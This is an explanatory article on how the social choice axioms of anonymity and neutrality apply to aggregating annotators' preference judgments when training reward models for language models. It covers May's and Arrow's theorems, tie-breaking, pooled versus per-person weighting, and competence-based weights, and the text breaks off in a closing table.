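# Anonymity and Neutrality in Aggregating Human Feedback for AI

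## What the two axioms say and what follows from them

Anonymity and neutrality are two axioms of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision. Anonymity holds when the decision stays the same after voters exchange ballots. Neutrality holds when renaming the options on every ballot renames the winner in the same way. Theorists formulated both axioms for elections and committees. The axioms are relevant to artificial intelligence because developers train language models on the judgments of many people who disagree, and the training procedure has to resolve those disagreements.

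### Training on comparisons as a vote

The usual procedure starts with a prompt and two possible responses to it. An annotator, a person whose judgments the developer uses in training, marks the better response. From many such comparisons the developer fits a reward model, a function r that gives each response a score, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score high. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores turn into choices:

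P(annotator prefers a to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Equal scores give a chance of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent. To fit r, the developer minimises the logistic loss, with the sum running over every comparison in the dataset:

L(r) = − Σ log σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response))

This is a voting rule, though nobody designed it as one. The annotators are the voters, the responses are the options, and all of an annotator's submissions together are one ballot. Suppose n annotators each compare the same two responses, a and b, and k of them prefer a. The loss is smallest where σ(r(a) − r(b)) = k/n, which means r(a) − r(b) = log(k/(n − k)). That gap is positive exactly when k is more than half of n, so on a single pair the procedure is a majority vote, and the size of the gap grows with the size of the majority. (If everyone agrees, the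 best gap is infinite, and developers have to limit it by other means.) With many responses, and annotators who each see different pairs, it is much less obvious what kind of vote the procedure is, and axioms are a way to find out.

### The definitions

There are n annotators and m responses. Annotator i submits a ballot Bᵢ, which for now is a complete ranking of the responses. The rule f takes the list of ballots and returns a winner or a set of tied winners. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) defines the axioms in essentially this form.

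Anonymity: f(B_π(1), …, B_π(n)) = f(B₁, …, Bₙ) for every permutation π of the annotators.

Neutrality requires that f(ρ(B₁), …, ρ(Bₙ)) = ρ(f(B₁, …, Bₙ)) for every permutation ρ of the responses, where ρ(Bᵢ) is the ballot Bᵢ with each response r replaced by ρ(r).

Mathematicians would say that the outcome is invariant when voters change places and equivariant when options do.

Suppose three annotators compare a short answer and a long answer. Annotators 1 and 2 prefer the short one, and annotator 3 prefers the long one. If annotators 1 and 3 exchange ballots, the short answer still has two votes, so an anonymous rule returns the same result as before. The rule "do what annotator 1 prefers" violates anonymity because it returns the short answer before the exchange and the long one after it.

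Exchanging the two names on all the original ballots tests whether a rule is neutral. Annotators 1 and 2 now prefer the long answer, so a neutral rule that returned the short answer before has to return the long one now. The rule "the short answer wins unless all three prefer the long one" returns the short answer both times, so it is not neutral. It is still anonymous, because it only counts votes.

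Anonymity in this sense has little to do with privacy. A parliament that publishes how each member voted can still satisfy the axiom, and a dataset without names can come from a procedure that violates it by giving some people far more influence than others. Neutrality allows some options to be better than others, but requires the rule to choose among them using only the ballots.

### Two options

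With two options the axioms come close to picking out a single rule. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions. Write +1 for a ballot that favours a, −1 for one that favours b and 0 for indifference, and use the same numbers for the verdict, with 0 as a tie. The conditions are:

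- Decisiveness: the rule returns exactly one of the three verdicts for every possible list of ballots. A tie counts as a verdict.
- Anonymity, as above.
- Neutrality, which here means f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ), where Dᵢ is the ballot of voter i.
- Positive responsiveness: if the verdict is a tie or a win for a, and one voter then moves towards a while nobody else moves, a wins outright.

Majority rule clearly meets all four conditions, and the proof that no other rule does is short. Hansen (2009) sets it out in steps in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, seminar slides that borrow May's title.

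1. By anonymity, the verdict depends only on how many voters submitted +1, how many 0 and how many −1.
2. Suppose equally many voters favour a and b, and suppose a wins. Reverse every ballot. Neutrality now makes b the winner. But the counts are what they were, so by step 1 the winner is still a. That is a contradiction, and the same argument excludes a win for b. Equal counts therefore give a tie.
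3. Suppose a leads by one vote. Change one supporter of a to indifference, and the counts are equal, which is a tie by step 2. Change that voter back, and positive responsiveness makes a the winner. The same move takes a lead of one to a lead of two, and so on up.
4. If b leads, reverse every ballot, apply step 3, and use neutrality to reverse the verdict.

Many annotation forms do not allow indifference. For that case, Grossi proves a version for an odd number of voters that replaces positive responsiveness with monotonicity, which means that extra support never turns a winner into a loser. Suppose a rule let the smaller side win at a split of, say, three to two. By anonymity and neutrality, the smaller side would have to win at every three-to-two split, whoever was on it and whichever option they preferred. Then an option could win with two votes and lose after gaining a third, which monotonicity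 forbids.

Positive responsiveness excludes more rules than it may seem to. Grossi also states that quota rules are the only ones that remain if a rule may return ties and only has to be anonymous, neutral and monotonic. Under a quota rule, an option wins if it reaches some fixed number of votes above half, the same for both options, and otherwise the result is a tie. A developer who discards every comparison on which fewer than four in five annotators agree is using a quota rule, which both axioms permit.

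No condition in the theorem follows from the others. Suppose three annotators have weights of 3, 1 and 1, and the side with more total weight wins. (Unequal weights can be the right choice when annotators differ in competence.) This rule is decisive, neutral and positively responsive, but not anonymous. If annotator 1 prefers a and the other two prefer b, a wins, but if annotators 1 and 2 exchange ballots, b wins. The rule "a wins unless b gets at least two thirds of the votes" violates neutrality. With three annotators and no abstentions it is the same as majority rule, so the difference shows only in larger groups. With five annotators, b needs four votes. If three prefer b and two prefer a, a wins. If a and b are then swapped on every ballot, neutrality requires b to win, but a wins again. Hansen gives similar examples for both conditions. He also quotes May's summary that a rule other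 than simple majority will sometimes fail to give a definite result, or favour one person, or favour one option, or fail to respond positively to what people want.

One can accept the proof and still doubt that anonymity is the right way to express equality among voters. Josyula, Tamuz and Yariv point out that many procedures give voters identical roles and yet violate it. Suppose nine annotators are split into three teams of three, and an option wins if it has a majority in two of the teams. Every annotator has the same role, but four votes win if they are split evenly between two teams and lose if three of them are in one team. Anonymity forbids this because it requires the result to stay the same when any annotators exchange ballots, including across teams. Under the weaker symmetry that Josyula and colleagues study, a winning group can be a vanishing share of a large population, though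 never smaller than about the square root of the population size. That is some reason to prefer anonymity, since equal roles alone can let quite a small minority decide the outcome if its members are in the right teams or positions.

### Three options or more, and Arrow's theorem

May's uniqueness result covers only two options, but a prompt has far more possible responses. May thought that the group's choice from a larger set could be built from its choices between pairs. The economist Kenneth Arrow replied, in a passage that Hansen reproduces, that this works only if the pairwise choices are transitive, and that many rules satisfy May's conditions when there are more than two options. Two such rules are plurality, which counts first places, and the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. Suppose three annotators rank a over b over c,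 and two rank b over c over a. Plurality picks a, by three first places to two. The Borda count picks b, with 7 points to 6 for a and 2 for c. Both rules are anonymous and neutral, so the axioms do not determine which one to use.

Arrow's own theorem, first published in 1950, concerns rules that return a collective ranking of all the options for every possible list of ballots. He required three things:

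- Pareto: if everybody ranks x above y, the collective ranking does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose ranking is always the collective one.

With three or more options, no rule has all three properties.

Anonymity is not one of Arrow's conditions, but it is stronger than his ban on dictators. A dictatorship cannot be anonymous, because the outcome changes when the dictator swaps ballots with someone who disagrees. But a rule can have no dictator and still not be anonymous. If four annotators' votes have weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1, annotator 1 is not a dictator, because the other three can outvote her together. Yet she wins with any one ally, while two of the others lose if the remaining two vote against them. Arrow's result therefore covers every anonymous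 rule and many that are not anonymous.

Neutrality is not on the list either, but the proof derives a form of it. A group of voters is decisive for x over y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever everyone in the group does. Grossi proves that a group decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair. Suppose a group is decisive for x over y, and take any other pair, w and z. Consider ballots on which group members rank w over x over y over z, while everyone else ranks w over x and y over z but may order w and z either way. The collective ranking puts w above x and y above z by Pareto, and x above y because the group is decisive, so it puts w above z. By independence, the collective order of w and z depends only on how individuals order those two, and voters outside the group could order them either way. The group is therefore decisive for w over z. Pairs that overlap need only small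 changes to the argument. The rest of the proof shows that the members common to two decisive groups also form a decisive group, so decisive groups shrink until a single voter remains.

In Arrow's framework, Pareto and independence therefore prevent a developer from dividing authority by subject. Suppose a developer lets a panel of physicians decide between two particular medical answers, whatever the other annotators prefer, and leaves the other responses to the wider pool. The panel then decides between every pair of responses. Rules in actual use, including the Borda count, avoid this result by giving up independence.

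### The clash with always naming one winner

So far, rules could return ties. A resolute rule always returns exactly one winner, which a system may need if it has to send one answer to one user. Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, observes that theorists widely regard anonymity and neutrality as minimal demands of fairness, and that even with two voters and two options, no resolute rule can satisfy both. Suppose annotator 1 prefers a, annotator 2 prefers b, and the rule returns a. If we swap a and b on both ballots, the winner must become b by neutrality. But the new ballots are the old ones with the annotators exchanged, so by anonymity the winner must still be a.

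The same problem can arise with an odd number of annotators. Three annotators with the rankings a over b over c, b over c over a, and c over a over b form a Condorcet cycle. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a turns each ballot into one that another annotator already holds. Neutrality would then require any single winner to change, but anonymity would require it to stay the same.

Hervé Moulin worked out exactly when this happens. Two different conditions circulate under his name, and Ozkes and Sanver (2020), in *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited*, set them side by side:

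- An anonymous, neutral and resolute rule exists if and only if m, the number of options, is not a sum of divisors of n that are greater than 1. Divisors may repeat.
- Such a rule exists that is also efficient, meaning that it never returns an option when everyone prefers some other one, if and only if n has no prime divisor less than or equal to m. An equivalent formula is gcd(n, m!) = 1.

Bubboloni and Gori (2018), in *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*, likewise state the gcd formula for efficient rules, while Xia gives the divisor-sum condition for rules in general. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) contains a separate proof of that condition. Ozkes and Sanver note that the gcd formula also holds without efficiency if the rule must return a complete strict ranking and not just a winner. This may be why the two conditions are easy to confuse.

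| Annotators (n) | Responses (m) | Anonymous, neutral, resolute rule? | Efficient one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | no | no |
| 2 | 3 | yes | no |
| 3 | 2 | yes (majority) | yes |
| 3 | 3 | no | no |
| 6 | 5 | no | no |
| 7 | 4 | yes | yes |
| 10 | 3 | yes | no |

An example with six annotators and five responses shows where the divisors come from. Since 5 = 2 + 3, we can split the responses into {a, b} and {c, d, e}, and define a "shift" that exchanges a with b and moves c to d, d to e and e to c. Annotator 1 submits any ranking, annotator 2 submits the same ranking after one shift, annotator 3 after two, and so on. Six shifts return every response to its starting place, because 2 and 3 both divide 6. Applying one more shift to every ballot therefore gives each annotator the next annotator's ballot, and gives annotator 6 the ballot of annotator 1. Anonymity requires the winner to stay the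 same, and neutrality requires it to shift. Both cannot hold, because the shift moves every response.

Where the table has a "yes" followed by a "no", the rule exists but nobody would want it. For example, suppose one annotator ranks a over b over c and another ranks b over a over c. Exchanging a and b gives the same ballots in the other order, so neither can be the sole winner, and the rule has to return c, which both rank last. *The finer structure of resolute, neutral, and anonymous social choice correspondences* (Campbell and Kelly, 2015) shows that whenever the options outnumber the smallest prime that divides the number of voters, every such rule sometimes returns something that everyone ranks near the bottom, so the gcd condition is the one that matters in practice.

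When the condition holds, a simple procedure from Ozkes and Sanver selects a single option. It keeps the options with the most first places, deletes the rest from all ballots, and repeats the count until no more options are deleted. The remaining options all have equally many first places, so their number divides n. Their number is also at most m, so if n has no divisor from 2 to m, only one option remains.

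A developer can avoid this problem by recruiting a prime number of annotators only if everyone ranks every response. Xia extends the analysis to partial ballots. Suppose there are five responses, a, b, c, d and e, and each annotator submits a single comparison. Two annotators can submit opposite comparisons of a and b, and three can form a cycle over c, d and e. Any number of annotators from two upwards can be divided into such pairs and triples, so for every such number there is a set of ballots with no possible winner.

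The number of votes on each pair affects how often real ballots fall into such a pattern. An exact tie is unusual when a pair has thousands of votes, but when it has only two, every disagreement is a tie.

### Three ways to break a tie

*Regret-free truth-telling voting rules* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fernandez, 2023) describes the standard way to get a single winner. An anonymous and neutral rule, which may return several winners, is applied first. Either a fixed order of the options or the ballot of one designated voter then breaks any tie.

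Letting a designated voter break ties preserves neutrality but violates anonymity. How much influence this gives her depends on how often ties occur. In a large group her tie-breaking role rarely matters, but with two annotators and two responses she decides every disagreement, so the rule is a dictatorship. Breaking ties by a fixed order of options preserves anonymity but violates neutrality. In the two-by-two case it creates a default response, which wins unless both annotators reject it. Developers can adopt such an order without noticing, for example by writing a program that looks for the highest score in a list and keeps the earlier entry when two scores are equal.

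The two repairs require different amounts of unequal treatment. Bubboloni and Gori study weaker axioms that divide voters into subcommittees and options into classes, and require equal treatment only within each. Their theorem implies that setting one voter apart, like the chair of a committee, is always enough to make an efficient and resolute rule possible while keeping full neutrality and treating all the other voters equally. Setting one option apart is enough only when there are two options. With more, the remaining options can still tie among themselves, and in general the developer needs an order for all of them.

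The remaining possibility is a lottery among the tied responses. It satisfies both axioms if they are applied to probabilities, since exchanging voters leaves the probabilities unchanged and, when options are renamed, their probabilities follow the new names. But the ballots then no longer determine the result. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, counts the coin flip as arbitrary outside information, like alphabetical order, and proves that a strict ranking of symmetric contestants always requires such information. This objection is fair for a committee that meets once, but weaker for a language model, which draws its responses at random anyway and answers the same question many times, so that two equally supported answers can each go to about half of the people who ask. Some voting rules, called maximal lotteries, use chance even when no two options are tied.

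## Whether standard preference learning counts annotators equally

When every annotator compares the same two responses once, fitting a reward model amounts to a majority vote in which everyone counts equally. In most annotation projects, however, one annotator may submit thousands of comparisons and another a dozen, and the two may never see the same pair. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) contrasts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training a model against a learned reward, with the standard setting of social choice theory. Each voter in the standard setting ranks all the options, while each annotator in RLHF judges only a small subset of the possible responses, with no guarantee about who judges which ones.

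This makes it easy to confuse anonymity with storing data without identities and with equal influence. Anonymity is the axiom that the result stays the same when voters exchange ballots. Storing data without identities means that the developer keeps no record of which annotator gave which judgment. Equal influence means that each annotator's preferences can move the result as far as anyone else's. In a simple majority election, anonymity ensures equal influence because everyone submits one ballot of the same size. In preference learning, a method can satisfy anonymity and still give some annotators more influence than others, even if the developer deletes their identities.

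### What a proof of anonymity covers

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design loss functions that make a reward model imitate particular voting rules. Their Soft Copeland loss imitates the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. Write Δ for the score gap r(a) − r(b), and let y be +1 if the annotator prefers a and −1 if she prefers b. The loss on one comparison is

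ℓ(Δ, y) = −y · s(Δ) + (c/2) · Δ²

where s is an increasing S-shaped function between −1 and 1 with s(−Δ) = −s(Δ), and the second term stops the gap from growing without limit.

An and colleagues prove that this loss is "neutral and anonymous". It is neutral because swapping the names of a and b changes the sign of both y and Δ. These changes cancel in y · s(Δ), and Δ² stays the same, so the loss is unchanged and the best gap reverses sign. It is anonymous because the total loss averages terms of the same form, one for each comparison, and no term depends on who made the comparison. The same reasoning works for the ordinary logistic loss, which depends only on the product of y and Δ.

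Both halves of the proof assume that the comparisons have already been made. The neutrality half therefore doesn't address which responses get compared. The anonymity half shows that all comparisons count equally, which doesn't establish that all people do.

### One annotator with eighty judgments

Suppose three annotators compare a concise answer with a detailed one. Annotator 1 gives 80 judgments, all for the concise answer. Annotators 2 and 3 give 10 each, all for the detailed one. In practice these judgments would come from different prompts, each with a concise and a detailed answer, but the effect is much the same on a reward model that learns a general preference for concision. As before, the best score gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two totals, here 80 to 20.

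| How the judgments count | For concise | For detailed | Score gap | Predicted preference for concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 80 | 20 | ln 4 = 1.39 | 80% |
| One vote per person | 1 | 2 | ln 0.5 = −0.69 | 33% |
| Pooled, after annotators 1 and 2 exchange all their judgments | 80 | 20 | 1.39 | 80% |
| Pooled, after annotators 1 and 2 exchange answers but keep their workloads | 10 | 90 | −2.20 | 10% |

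Pooling favours the concise answer, although two of the three people prefer the detailed one. To count each person equally, the developer can divide each annotator's loss by the number of comparisons she submitted.

Whether pooling satisfies anonymity depends on what counts as a ballot. If a ballot is everything a person submits, then when annotators 1 and 2 exchange ballots, annotator 2 takes over all 80 of annotator 1's judgments, annotator 1 takes over annotator 2's 10, and the totals do not change. Pooling passes this test, but so would an election in which people could cast as many votes as they liked. If the developer has fixed the workloads in advance, however, a ballot is only what a person would answer when asked. After the exchange, annotator 1 casts 80 votes for the detailed answer and annotator 2 casts 10 for the concise one, so the result reverses and pooling fails. This second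 version of the test seems more relevant wherever a contractor's schedule determines the workloads, since a schedule is not part of anyone's preferences.

Pooling is right if all annotators are trying to measure the same thing and differ only through independent errors. In that case, 80 measurements deserve more weight than 10, whoever made them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the assumption behind standard reward modelling, in which annotators are interchangeable and disagreement is noise. But if people want different things, annotator 1's 80 judgments are very good evidence of what annotator 1 wants and almost no evidence of what the other two want.

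Halpern and colleagues also report that many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority label. Each person then gets at most one vote per pair, but someone who labels 80 pairs still helps decide eight times as many majority labels as someone who labels 10.

### Labelling shares as weights

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out how much influence each annotator gets when the developer pools everything. They describe each response by a list of features and assume that annotator n's utility is a weighted sum of those features, with weights θₙ. For a question z that offers two responses, α_z is the difference between their features. An annotator or model with weights θ picks the first response with probability σ(α_z · θ). The *impact* of a model is

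ψ(θ) = E_z [ α_z · (σ(α_z · θ) − ½) ]

Here ψ(θ) is the average shift in the features of the chosen responses, compared with choosing between the two responses at random. Annotator n's utility from the model, relative to random choice, is then θₙ · ψ(θ).

If annotator n supplies a share λₙ of all labels, the pooled model satisfies

ψ(θ_pooled) = Σ λₙ ψ(θₙ)

so its impact is the average of the impacts that the annotators' own preferences would have, weighted by labelling share. The derivation is short.

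1. At the minimum of the logistic loss the gradient is zero, which means E_z[α_z · (μ_z − σ(α_z · θ_pooled))] = 0, where μ_z is the proportion of labels on question z that favour the first response.
2. That proportion is itself a weighted average over annotators: μ_z = Σ λₙ σ(α_z · θₙ).
3. Substitute, and subtract one half from both sides. The shares add up to one, so the half can go inside the sum, and the result follows.

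In the example with three annotators, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The pooled model behaves as if it drew one annotator at random for each question and answered as that person would, with an 80 percent chance of drawing annotator 1.

The result assumes that utilities are linear in fixed features, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the training questions resemble those in deployment, and that each annotator's share of the labels is the same on every question. If the shares vary, the lottery still works, but its odds differ between questions, so an annotator who labels most of the medical prompts has most of the influence on medical answers.

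Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that the deployed model chooses with the same probabilities that the reward model predicts. Developers often train the model to favor high-reward responses more strongly than that. In the standard formula, which Halpern and colleagues give, the trained model's probability for a response is proportional to its probability under the base policy times exp(β · r), where β sets how heavily training weights reward. If the base policy gives the two answers equal probability, a model trained with β = 1 gives the concise one 80 percent of the time. With β = 3, the odds rise to 4³ to 1, so the model gives the concise answer, which annotator 1 prefers, about 98 percent of the time.

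Under the same assumptions, annotators gain by exaggerating their preferences. Suppose an annotator mildly prefers concise answers, so that by the Bradley–Terry model she would pick them 60 percent of the time. If she picks the concise answer every time instead, the pooled model's rate of concise answers rises by 0.4 times her share of the labels. That is 4 percentage points if she supplies a tenth of the labels and 32 if she supplies four fifths. Because she prefers concise answers, she benefits from the change. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in general, an annotator's utility keeps rising as she scales up her reported preferences, so no report is best. The incentive disappears only when annotators already pick their preferred response every time and cannot exaggerate further, but even then their labelling shares stay as unequal as before.

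It is unclear how much this matters when the annotators are paid workers with no stake in the model. Dai and Fleisig think strategic voting is a less pressing concern for preference learning than for elections. They cite work by Hardt and colleagues on classifiers, in which around 10 percent of evaluators had to coordinate to change the learned model substantially. But that is reassuring only if labels are spread fairly evenly, because an annotator who supplies a tenth of the labels may be able to have the same effect alone.

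Wojtowicz and colleagues call pooled training "anonymous RLHF" because it ignores annotators' identities, not because it satisfies the anonymity axiom. They point out that this training already sets the weights λₙ implicitly, through who enters the labelling pool.

### How uneven workloads are, and when it matters

There is little evidence on how many samples each annotator labels in practice. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) provides some for MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between model responses. It estimates how reliable each annotator was and reports a long tail of very low scores, which it attributes mainly to people who had labelled too few samples for a stable estimate. Those people would also have very little weight in pooled training.

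Uneven workloads do not always distort the result. Let kᵢ be the number of judgments from annotator i, and pᵢ the fraction of them that favour the concise answer. Then

pooled share − average share per person = Cov(kᵢ, pᵢ) / mean(kᵢ)

where Cov is the covariance across annotators. If prolific annotators have the same tastes as everyone else, the covariance is zero and pooling does no harm. In the example above it accounts for the whole difference between 80 and 33 percent.

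*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) computes one of its main statistics twice, once weighting each pair equally and once weighting each annotator equally, so that prolific annotators could not dominate. The two versions differed by less than one point in every category. This is mildly encouraging, but it concerns a summary statistic in one study, not a trained reward model. A developer can run such a check only if the dataset links judgments to annotators, and *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) observes that preference datasets typically do not.

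### What a developer loses by dropping identities

A developer who doesn't keep annotators' identities also loses information about how divided people are. Suppose half of one population always prefers concise responses and the other half always prefers detailed ones, while everyone in a second population is indifferent and picks at random. If each person makes one comparison, both populations split about 50–50. If each person makes two, everyone in the divided population makes the same choice twice, while about half of the indifferent population makes mixed choices. If the developer then deletes the identities, both populations again split about 50–50, and the developer can't tell them apart.

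This matters for any objective that depends on how benefits are distributed. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response that is worth 2 to everyone and another that is worth 3 to half of the annotators and 1 to the rest. Both have an average utility of 2. An egalitarian objective such as Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities together, ranks the first response higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. If each annotator gives only one comparison, no method can reliably tell which response ranks higher under such an objective.

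Ge and colleagues prove precise versions of these claims. They represent each annotator's preferences as a unit vector and assume that utility is linear in a known numerical representation of the responses. They also assume that annotators always pick the response with the higher utility. Finally, they assume that the developer can draw on a large population and can find a pair of responses that differ in any direction she chooses.

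One comparison per annotator is then enough to find the response with the highest average utility. A person's answers, averaged over questions in all directions, point along her preference vector. Answers from many people therefore reveal the average vector, which is all that average utility depends on. But suppose half of the annotators have the vector v and the other half −v. Every question splits them 50–50, whatever v is. The developer cannot learn v, and so cannot distinguish a response that half of the people love and half hate from one to which everyone is indifferent.

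Two comparisons from the same annotator solve the problem. The developer can average the product of the two answers across annotators, which shows how preferences vary as well as their average. Ge and colleagues prove that two answers per person determine the entire distribution of preferences, although estimating all of it takes more annotators than estimating the average.

The positive result for single comparisons is more fragile than the negative one. It uses vectors of length one, which imply that everybody's preferences are equally strong overall, and Halpern and colleagues note that with only two responses, populations with different average utility can produce identical win rates. The negative result does not depend on such assumptions, because a developer who can ask fewer kinds of question learns even less. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar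 argument by Chidambaram and colleagues, who conclude that developers need richer feedback than binary labels. Strength of preference is one option. In the model of Ge and colleagues, one answer per person is enough if it records whether the preference exceeds some threshold and the developer can control how much the two responses differ.

A developer can protect annotators' privacy by using a random code to link each person's answers, and still estimate the spread of preferences, count each person once, and choose the weights deliberately. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled training can reproduce any weighted average of annotators' preferences if the developer reweights individual annotators' labels, but that with equal weights on every question it can match at most one set of preferences exactly.

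## Arguments for and against giving annotators unequal weight

A developer who can link judgments to annotators can decide how much each annotator should count. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note that the anonymity axiom rules out all weighted voting, but they suggest reasons a developer might give it up. Some annotators may have more experience or better ratings, and some may take their opinions from each other, so their matching answers are not independent evidence. They leave open whether the norms of democratic voting should apply to AI training.

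### The argument from accuracy

Experience matters most when annotators are trying to find a correct answer. Suppose one of two responses gives the right dose of a drug, and annotator i identifies it with probability pᵢ. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, looked for the best neutral rule for people who share a goal but differ in ability. The answer is a weighted majority vote in which annotator i has the weight

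wᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

The argument assumes that there is a correct answer everyone is trying to find, that the developer knows each pᵢ, and that annotators make their errors independently. It also assumes that the two responses are equally likely to be correct before any feedback is collected, and that the two possible mistakes are equally bad.

1. If a is correct, annotator i votes for a with probability pᵢ. If b is correct, she votes for a with probability 1 − pᵢ. Her vote for a therefore multiplies the odds that a is correct by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and a vote for b divides them by the same factor.
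2. Because errors are independent, the factors from different annotators multiply.
3. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Starting from even odds, the log-odds that a is correct equal the total weight of those who voted for a minus the total weight of those who voted for b.
4. The rule that is right most often picks the likelier response, which is the one with more total weight behind it.

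Someone who guesses at random has a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight.

Suppose annotator 1 is right 90 percent of the time and four others are right 60 percent of the time. Annotator 1's weight is ln 9 = 2.20, and each of the others has a weight of ln 1.5 = 0.41, for a total of 1.62. Annotator 1 outweighs the other four combined, so the best rule is a dictatorship. That rule is right 90 percent of the time, against about 79 percent for simple majority. Even when all four disagree with her, she is right with probability 64 percent.

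If the other four stay at 60 percent, the best rule depends on annotator 1 as follows.

| Accuracy of annotator 1 | Best rule |
|---|---|
| 50 to 69% | simple majority |
| 69 to 83.5% | annotator 1 wins if at least one other agrees with her |
| above 83.5% | annotator 1 decides alone |

With an odd number of annotators, simple majority is optimal when even the least competent majority has more combined weight than the remaining annotators. Equal voting is therefore often still the best rule when annotators differ moderately in competence. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* covers the general question of when simple majority is optimal.

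Less competent people can still influence the result under weighted voting. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider two experts who are right 90 percent of the time and three other people who are right 60 percent of the time. The best rule follows the experts when they agree and lets the majority of the other three decide when they don't. It is right 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for one expert alone and 87.7 percent for a simple majority of all five.

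### Correlated errors

Suppose five annotators are each right 70 percent of the time, but three of them ask the same colleague and copy the reply. Those three always agree, so they decide every simple majority vote, and the result is right 70 percent of the time. If each of the three instead gets a third of a vote, the result is a majority of three independent judgments, which is right 78 percent of the time. Unequal weights improve accuracy here even though all five annotators are equally competent.

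Shapley and Grofman generally advise grouping voters whose errors are correlated into blocs, finding the best rule for each bloc, and applying the log-odds weights to the blocs. In one of their examples, nine voters who are right 60 percent of the time on average belong to three districts, and errors are correlated only within a district. A majority of district majorities is right 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 88.6 percent for a simple majority of all nine. The first rule is the two-out-of-three-teams rule, which is not anonymous.

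This advice is hard to apply to preference data, because two annotators who agree on everything may be copying the same source or may share a religion. Copying is a reason to give them less weight as sources of information, but reducing their weight because they share values penalises them for belonging to a large group.

### Competence the developer has to estimate

The developer also has to know who the experts are. If annotator 1 in the first example is no better than the other four, making her a dictator lowers accuracy from 68 to 60 percent, a loss of 8 points, compared with a gain of 11 points if she is right 90 percent of the time. Dictatorship beats simple majority only if her true accuracy is above about 73 percent. A short test is not enough to establish that an annotator is this accurate, because among a hundred annotators who are right 60 percent of the time, about five would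 get nine or more out of ten questions right by luck.

*Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) compares how likely the expert rule and the majority rule are to be optimal, given assumptions about how expertise varies among panel members. It finds that the expert rule is much more likely to be optimal, especially for large panels. But a rule that is rarely optimal can still be almost as accurate as the best one, and Shapley and Grofman expect simple majority to be close to optimal in many large groups.

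Competence also varies by subject. One common model multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number specific to each annotator, so that people with high numbers choose the better response more reliably. The log-odds of choosing it equal the number times the gap, so the number is the annotator's Nitzan–Paroush weight up to a constant factor. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that this number stays the same in every context. However, a physician may deserve a high number for judging answers about drug doses and an ordinary one for judging poems.

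When there is no answer key, developers often estimate annotators' competence from how much they agree with other annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* proposes a recent method of this kind. The algorithm infers a "true preference" for each comparison, giving more weight to annotators with lower estimated error rates. It then updates those estimates by checking each annotator against the inferred preferences, and repeats both steps. Training gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree.

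Suppose that, ignoring ties, seven annotators always prefer the concise answer and three always prefer the detailed one. Two explanations fit equally well: the concise answer is always better and three people are always wrong, or the detailed answer is always better and seven people are always wrong. An algorithm that starts from the majority vote settles on the first explanation and gives the three a reliability of zero. On the method's agreement scale of 0 to 1, a seven-to-three split scores 0.12 when all ten annotators have equal reliability, but 1, as if everyone had agreed, when the three have a reliability of zero. According to the paper, its latent preference is not meant to impose one objectively correct answer, but it has that effect in a case like this.

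A procedure that weights annotators by their estimated reliability can still satisfy anonymity. If two annotators exchange everything they submitted, their estimated reliabilities move with the ballots and the result stays the same. Anonymity therefore excludes weights assigned to people in advance, such as extra votes for a medical degree, but not weights that the developer computes from the ballots using one formula for everyone. A developer who wants to protect minorities needs a further requirement besides anonymity.

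### What annotators are there to do

The remaining premise is that there is a correct answer. Shapley and Grofman suggest that even where there seems to be none, "correct" can mean whatever a majority of an infinitely large population would choose. An annotator's competence is then how reliably she matches that majority. If she has minority tastes and reports them honestly, she may match it less than half the time, in which case her optimal weight is negative and her vote for a response counts against it. A negative weight makes sense if the goal is to predict the majority's choice, but not if the goal is to give each annotator a say in the decision.

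Whether annotation is more like a forecast or an election depends on why the developer consults annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning that their decision gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not it is correct. The table adds what each role implies for anonymity.

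| Role of annotators | Coyne's example | Sensible basis for weights | Does anonymity bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | whether the model's tone should be excited or neutral | agreement with the designers | no |
| Evidence about facts | whether a medication dose is correct | competence and independence | no |
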